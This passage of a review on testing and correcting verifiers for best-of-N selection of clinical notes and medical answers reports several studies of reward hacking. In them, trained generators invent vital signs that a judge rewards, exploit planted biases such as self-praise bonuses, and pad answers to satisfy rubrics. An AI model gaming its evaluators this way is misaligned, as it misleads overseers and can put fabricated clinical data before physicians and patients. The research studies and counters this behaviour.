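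A comparison between two larger verifiers is more convincing because both have 72 billion parameters. One is an outcome reward model and the other is a process reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on carefully filtered labels. The process reward model scored about twice as high on error-finding (78.3 versus 38.9), but its selections were correct only slightly more often (69.3% versus 68.9%).

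Zhang and colleagues report both scores for 12 verifiers. The correlation between the scores is 0.70, but it falls to 0.31 without the two process reward models that the paper introduces. The 14 versions of the clinical verifier showed a similar pattern.

The mismatch occurs because language models often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, especially on hard problems. These solutions count as correct under the answer key. A verifier that detects the faulty step gives the solution a low score and may choose one with a wrong answer instead, while a verifier that misses the step is not penalized. ProcessBench contains 521 such solutions. Apart from the two new process reward models, every process reward model tested on them detected fewer than half of the errors on average.

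Verifiers chosen for their selection scores can end up ignoring the reasoning. Four of the process reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the final answer, so these models behaved much like outcome reward models.

Which verifier is better depends on what the solution is for. The more lenient one is enough for someone who only needs the final answer, but a student who wants to learn from the solution needs the stricter one, even though scoring against the answer key doesn't reward strictness.

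### Medical questions with known answers

Medical verifiers can also work well when there is an answer key. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model to check each step of a medical argument against passages from clinical guidelines and other medical texts. Like the clinical note verifier, it is based on Llama 3.1 8B and learned from labels produced by a language model. Yun and colleagues used it to choose among up to 64 answers per question on seven benchmarks. Five are multiple-choice, and the other two ask for a free-text diagnosis, which Gemini 2.0 Flash judged right or wrong.

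With best-of-N sampling, average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 64.8% for Llama 3.1 8B answering once. Not all of that gain comes from selection, because Yun and colleagues had also trained the generator on answers the verifier scored highly. Meerkat, an earlier medical model by some of the same researchers, provides a cleaner comparison. Meerkat alone scored 71.3% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Yun and colleagues report that adding their verifier raised this to over 80%.

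They also tried adding up the verifier's scores for all candidates with the same final answer and choosing the answer with the highest total. This beat ordinary best-of-N sampling on four of the five multiple-choice benchmarks but on neither of the free-text ones. When scores are added up, those of many candidates can outweigh the verifier's mistake about one of them, but the method can't be used for clinical notes, which have no final answer to group them by.

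The medical results don't show that checking medical reasoning is easier than judging notes. A multiple-choice question has one right option, and physicians' preferences don't affect the score. As in mathematics, a correct choice also gets credit when the reasoning behind it is faulty.

*MedPRMBench* (2026) tests medical verifiers, including the one from Yun and colleagues, on individual steps. A step counts as accepted if the verifier gives it a probability of at least 0.5. Best-of-N sampling doesn't depend on such a threshold. The clinical note verifier would have scored poorly on a test like this, because it often rejected the gold references even though it ranked them well.

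### When does a test predict selection quality?

A test is most likely to predict how well a verifier selects when the test uses the same generator and standard of judgement as the selection task, and candidates that differ in similar ways. The table shows how far six of the studies met these conditions.

| Study | Same generator | Similar candidates | Same standard | Did the test predict selection quality? |
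|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, general questions | No | Partly | Mostly | Yes |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, cultural knowledge | Mostly no | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues, edited paragraphs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, roughly |
| Ma and colleagues, personal preferences | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Fein and colleagues, stories | No | No | Partly | Only weakly |
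| Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, mathematics | Partly | Yes | No | Only weakly |

The standard of judgement seems to matter most for ranking verifiers. In the first two studies, the test used outputs from many models but still identified the verifiers that selected well, because the test and the selection task rewarded mostly the same thing. In mathematics, the candidates were similar but the standards differed, and large differences in how well verifiers found errors had little effect on selection.

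The generator and the candidates have more effect on a verifier's accuracy in use. If the candidates are more alike than the test outputs, accuracy will fall even if the standard stays the same, as probably happened with the stories. These are only six studies, and they differ in many other ways. The first two also compared the most verifiers, with a wide range of ability, which makes a strong correlation easier to find.

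By these conditions, the clinical preference test should be a better guide than the error test, because physicians chose between ordinary drafts from an early version of the same generator. However, the preference test used three drafts sampled at a single low temperature, while the reader study used 2,000 drafts sampled at fifteen different temperatures.

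## How can a verifier be tested and corrected before it is used to select?

A test of a verifier is most informative when it uses the drafts the verifier will actually choose from. For clinical notes, it could work like this:

1. The generator writes N drafts for each visit, with the N and the temperature planned for real use.
2. The verifier selects one draft, and the software picks another at random.
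3. Physicians read both without knowing which is which. They say which they would rather use, and separately whether either has an error that could affect care.
4. Several physicians judge each visit, and the report of the test includes how often they agreed.

The test must include the verifier's top choices because its rare large mistakes are concentrated among them. It also needs a separate question about errors because physicians may prefer a note that contains one. Wang and colleagues call for checking their verifier's output at large scale for overlooked errors, and for covering more error types than their four. A small test can easily miss rare serious errors. If physicians find none in 80 selected notes, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

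### How many visits are enough?

If selection has no effect, physicians will prefer the selected note in half of the visits, excluding ties. The table shows how many visits are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

| True win rate of the selected note | Visits needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 56.2% | 508 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
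| 77% | 25 |

With 80 visits, as in the clinical preference test, the chance of distinguishing a true rate of 56.2% from a fixed 50% is below 20%.

A good verifier can be tested on far fewer visits than a weak one. In the normal model, if a verifier with a correlation of 0.56 chooses from 16 drafts, its choice would beat a random draft in about 77% of visits, and a test of 25 visits would probably be enough to detect this. With a correlation of 0.1, its choice would win in only 55% of visits.

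Extra visits improve the estimate of the win rate more than extra readers do. If two physicians agree on 65% of visits, three readings of one visit give about as much information as 1.9 readings of separate visits. Extra readers are still useful because only agreement between them can show whether the selected note is slightly better in every visit, or much better in most visits and much worse in the rest. Either pattern could produce a 60% win rate.

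### Finding the mistakes that selection will exploit

Correcting a verifier takes examples of its mistakes, and ordinary drafts may contain very few. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem at Abridge, the scribe company. A small language model wrote notes from ACI-BENCH conversations, and a second one, the judge, scored their completeness on nine items.

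One of these items is vital signs, and the judge gave credit for numbers nobody had mentioned. In one conversation, the doctor says only that the vital signs look normal. The note lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other invented readings, and the judge gave it 18 points out of 18.

Only one in 64 of the generator's ordinary notes (1.6%) had three or more invented vital signs. At that rate, a sample of eight notes has a 12% chance of including one, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 190 notes. Training the generator to score highly with the judge makes the fault common. In one run with the uncorrected judge, it appeared in 15 of 64 notes, so a sample of eight would have an 88% chance of including one.

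Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore looked for mistakes where the judge's preferences lead:

1. Train a copy of the generator to write notes that the uncorrected judge scores highly.
2. Have this copy write new notes for eight visits.
3. Calculate how likely the copy was to write each note. Then accept or reject the note at random, with a better chance of acceptance for less likely notes. The target was to accept about 80%.
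4. Label the first accepted note for each visit, recording its quality and any invented content.
5. Have another language model rewrite the judge's instructions to fix its disagreements with the labels.
6. Train the original generator against the corrected judge.

Step 3 is there because the copy may keep repeating whichever fault the judge rewards most. Favoring less likely notes brings in other faults too. The method is called envelope sampling, and it rests on a bound on how far the trained generator can fall short of one trained on true quality:

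shortfall ≤ (β/2) × C × V

Here β is how strongly training optimizes for the judge's score, and V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining errors on notes like those labelled. C is the largest factor by which training could make a note more common than it was in the labelling sample. If a fault appears in one in 1,000 sampled notes but in half of the notes after training, C is at least 500. Envelope sampling minimizes the worst-case C, provided that true quality and the corrected judge's scores both stay close to the original judge's scores, which usually can't be checked.

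The table gives the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) | Original judge's score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, generator untrained | 1.6% | 0.651 | 0.830 |
| Eight ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 | 0.875 |
| Eight notes from envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 | 0.852 |

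Correcting the verifier with ordinary notes did not remove the fault, and training then exploited it. Correcting it with envelope sampling prevented this, but the notes produced after training were hardly better than the untrained generator's.

The size of the effect is uncertain. One of the three runs produced 26 of the 38 badly fabricated notes in the middle row. The difference was much smaller when the researchers repeated the training twice with one run's corrected judges, with the fault appearing in 15 of 128 notes after the ordinary correction and 10 of 128 after the envelope correction. In an earlier experiment with other models, also a single run, the rates were 17.4% with the ordinary correction and 0.2% with the envelope correction. Even in that experiment, 65% of the notes still contained some substantial fabrication after the envelope correction, compared with 72% before any training.

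A second experiment, on trivia questions, shows the effect of the labels more clearly because the right answers are known. The user suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 ordinary labels lowered the error rate only to 33.5%, while 256 labels from envelope sampling lowered it to 2.1%.

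Skipping step 3 and labelling notes straight from the trained copy worked about as well on clinical notes. After 64 updates, the fault appeared in one of 192 notes with this simpler method, compared with four with envelope sampling and 29 with ordinary notes. But in simulations, step 3 made a large difference when the judge overrated several faults to different degrees.

The two major limits are that GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model, stood in for physicians when labelling notes and measuring quality, and that the method trains the generator instead of choosing among N drafts. The fault could still matter for best-of-N sampling. At a rate of 1.6%, a set of 16 drafts has a 22% chance of including a note with the fault, and a set of 2,000 would include about 31 such notes.

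The natural equivalent for best-of-N sampling is to label the verifier's top choices from a large set of drafts, which requires no extra training of the generator. Dandapanthula and colleagues didn't test this. The Mayo Clinic verifier would also be harder to correct, because it has no written instructions to edit. It would need new training examples, probably many more than eight.

### Learning what physicians prefer

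Fixing a fault in a verifier doesn't train it to predict which of two sound notes a physician would choose. Training it on physicians' choices between the generator's own drafts does this directly, but may take thousands of comparisons.

Clinicians' edits can supply training data, since each edited note is presumably better than its draft, but many edits add information that was not in the transcript. Jeong and colleagues trained generators on hospital summaries with simulated edits, which made the output more like clinicians' own summaries but also added unsupported content. When they removed unsupported edits and edits of personal style before training, they kept much of the improvement and largely avoided adding unsupported content. A verifier trained on unfiltered edits might likewise learn to reward details that nobody mentioned. If the verifier serves a single physician, the edits of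 style might be worth keeping.

Choosing the pairs carefully can also save labels. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes two common methods, which pair the best of N outputs with either the worst or a random one of the rest. In the normal model with 16 drafts, the best draft is on average 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the worst and 1.9 above a random other draft. Pairs with a larger gap in quality are easier to judge but less like the close decisions a verifier makes among its top candidates.

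Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, instead choose pairs for which the model's scores don't yet establish which output is better. A pair may not need a label, even if the size of its score difference is very uncertain, when one output is clearly ahead. They report more accurate reward models and better best-of-N results than with existing methods. Their theory assumes that every pair has a true winner, which is doubtful when physicians disagree. If 52% of physicians prefer one note, identifying the preferred note from that pair's own labels alone would take about 4,900 labels, and the choice would hardly matter because physicians are almost evenly split.

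Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little or no gain in win rate from selecting pairs, while each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. They favored pairs with a large estimated difference in quality, which is nearly the opposite of Zhao and Jun's rule, so their result doesn't refute Zhao and Jun. They also trained generators directly and used language models to provide the labels. The extra computing time would matter much less if physicians provided them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that its selection rules produced better reward models than fixed ways of forming pairs. Selection may therefore help, but the result seems to depend on the rule.

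In Jeong and colleagues' check of their simulated edits, nurse practitioners spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each. The table uses that rate to estimate how much physician time some of the tasks above would take.

| Task | Judgements | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Label eight notes to correct a judge | 8 | 2.4 |
| Probably find a fault that affects 1.6% of notes | 190 | 57 |
| Distinguish a 56.2% win rate from 50%, one reader per visit | 508 | 152 |
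| Collect 2,000 comparisons to train a verifier | 2,000 | 600 |

Those judgements concerned summaries of whole hospital stays, so notes from a single visit may take less time to judge. Still, checking a verifier's highest-scoring drafts for faults seems a sensible first use of a few physician hours.

### Written criteria and how models exploit them

Written criteria, or rubrics, need fewer labels because experts can state what they want directly. A language model then scores each output against the rubric. Several 2026 papers find reward hacking when a generator is trained on this score, meaning that the generator learns to raise its score without writing better answers.

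Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions and compared the scoring model's decisions with those of three stronger language models. With a weak scoring model on medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong scoring model, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak model often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or implied something without stating it.

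But better checking didn't solve the problem. After training with the strong scoring model, the three judges preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. The clinical judge that rewarded invented vital signs had a similar weakness.

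Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The generator exploited the bias in six of eight experiments, starting between steps 68 and 478. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. The generator tended to exploit a bias sooner if the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good answers. Such a bias is hard to notice because the high scores look deserved at first. For example, a full list of vital signs often belongs in a complete note.

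A partial remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the generator can't rely on any single criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Dropout*, using a cheap judge for training and a stronger one for evaluation. On medical questions, the generator trained without dropout peaked at 31.2% on the stronger judge and then fell, averaging 28.2% late in training, while its score on the cheap judge kept rising to 72%. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the late average on the stronger judge to 30.1%. Stopping training at the peak would have done slightly better, but finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much to run.

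These experiments trained generators over hundreds of steps and used language models to measure quality. Best-of-N sampling can't teach a generator new ways to exploit a rubric, so using a rubric to select should be safer than training on it, at least with few candidates. With many candidates, best-of-N will still find responses that exploit the rubric in ways the generator already produces.

### Rejecting bad drafts without choosing the best

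The clinical verifier is much better at spotting damaged notes than at predicting which notes physicians prefer, so it may be wiser to use it only to reject drafts and let a physician or a second model choose among the rest.

Suppose 10% of drafts have a serious error, and the verifier rejects 80% of those and 10% of the others. Then 83% of drafts pass, and 2.4% of these have a serious error. If a physician chooses from three drafts, the chance that at least one has a serious error falls from 27% without the verifier to 7% with it.

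Using the verifier only to reject drafts also limits the damage from its mistakes. Best-of-2,000 sampling can make a rare kind of draft 2,000 times as common among the selected notes, but rejecting 17% of drafts makes the others at most 1.2 times as common. If the verifier gave its highest scores to notes with invented vital signs, these would rise from 1.6% of drafts to 1.9% of those that pass, whereas best-of-N sampling might select them most of the time.

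A pass mark of 0.5 on the end-of-note score would have excluded many of the gold references. A better approach is to have physicians label ordinary drafts, then set the mark so that most of the acceptable drafts pass.

A physician who picks a favorite from three random drafts gains 0.85 standard deviations of quality by their own judgment. A verifier with a correlation of 0.56 would need nine or ten drafts to match that. But if each extra draft takes a minute to read, two extra drafts per visit add 40 minutes to a day with 20 visits, which could use up much of the time a scribe saves. It may be better to show physicians alternatives only for complicated visits and have a second model, trained on their preferences, choose for the rest. The second model would have its own faults, so the number of drafts should stay small. The rejection step also helps less if both models overrate the same bad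 notes.

Rubrics could be divided in the same way. Criteria about what a note must not contain, such as a drug the doctor never mentioned, could be used to reject notes, and criteria about length, order and emphasis could be used to choose among the rest.

The filter in Wang and colleagues' reader study was close to this design, but the same verifier then ranked the notes that passed, so the study can't show whether separating filtering from ranking works better.

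Testing the rejection step takes a lot of physician time because serious errors are fairly rare. Measuring an 80% detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 drafts with serious errors. If one draft in ten has such an error, physicians would have to read about 600. A quicker first check is to plant a single error in each of several hundred good notes and have physicians grade how serious each kind of error is. A verifier that misses many of these errors isn't ready for the longer test.
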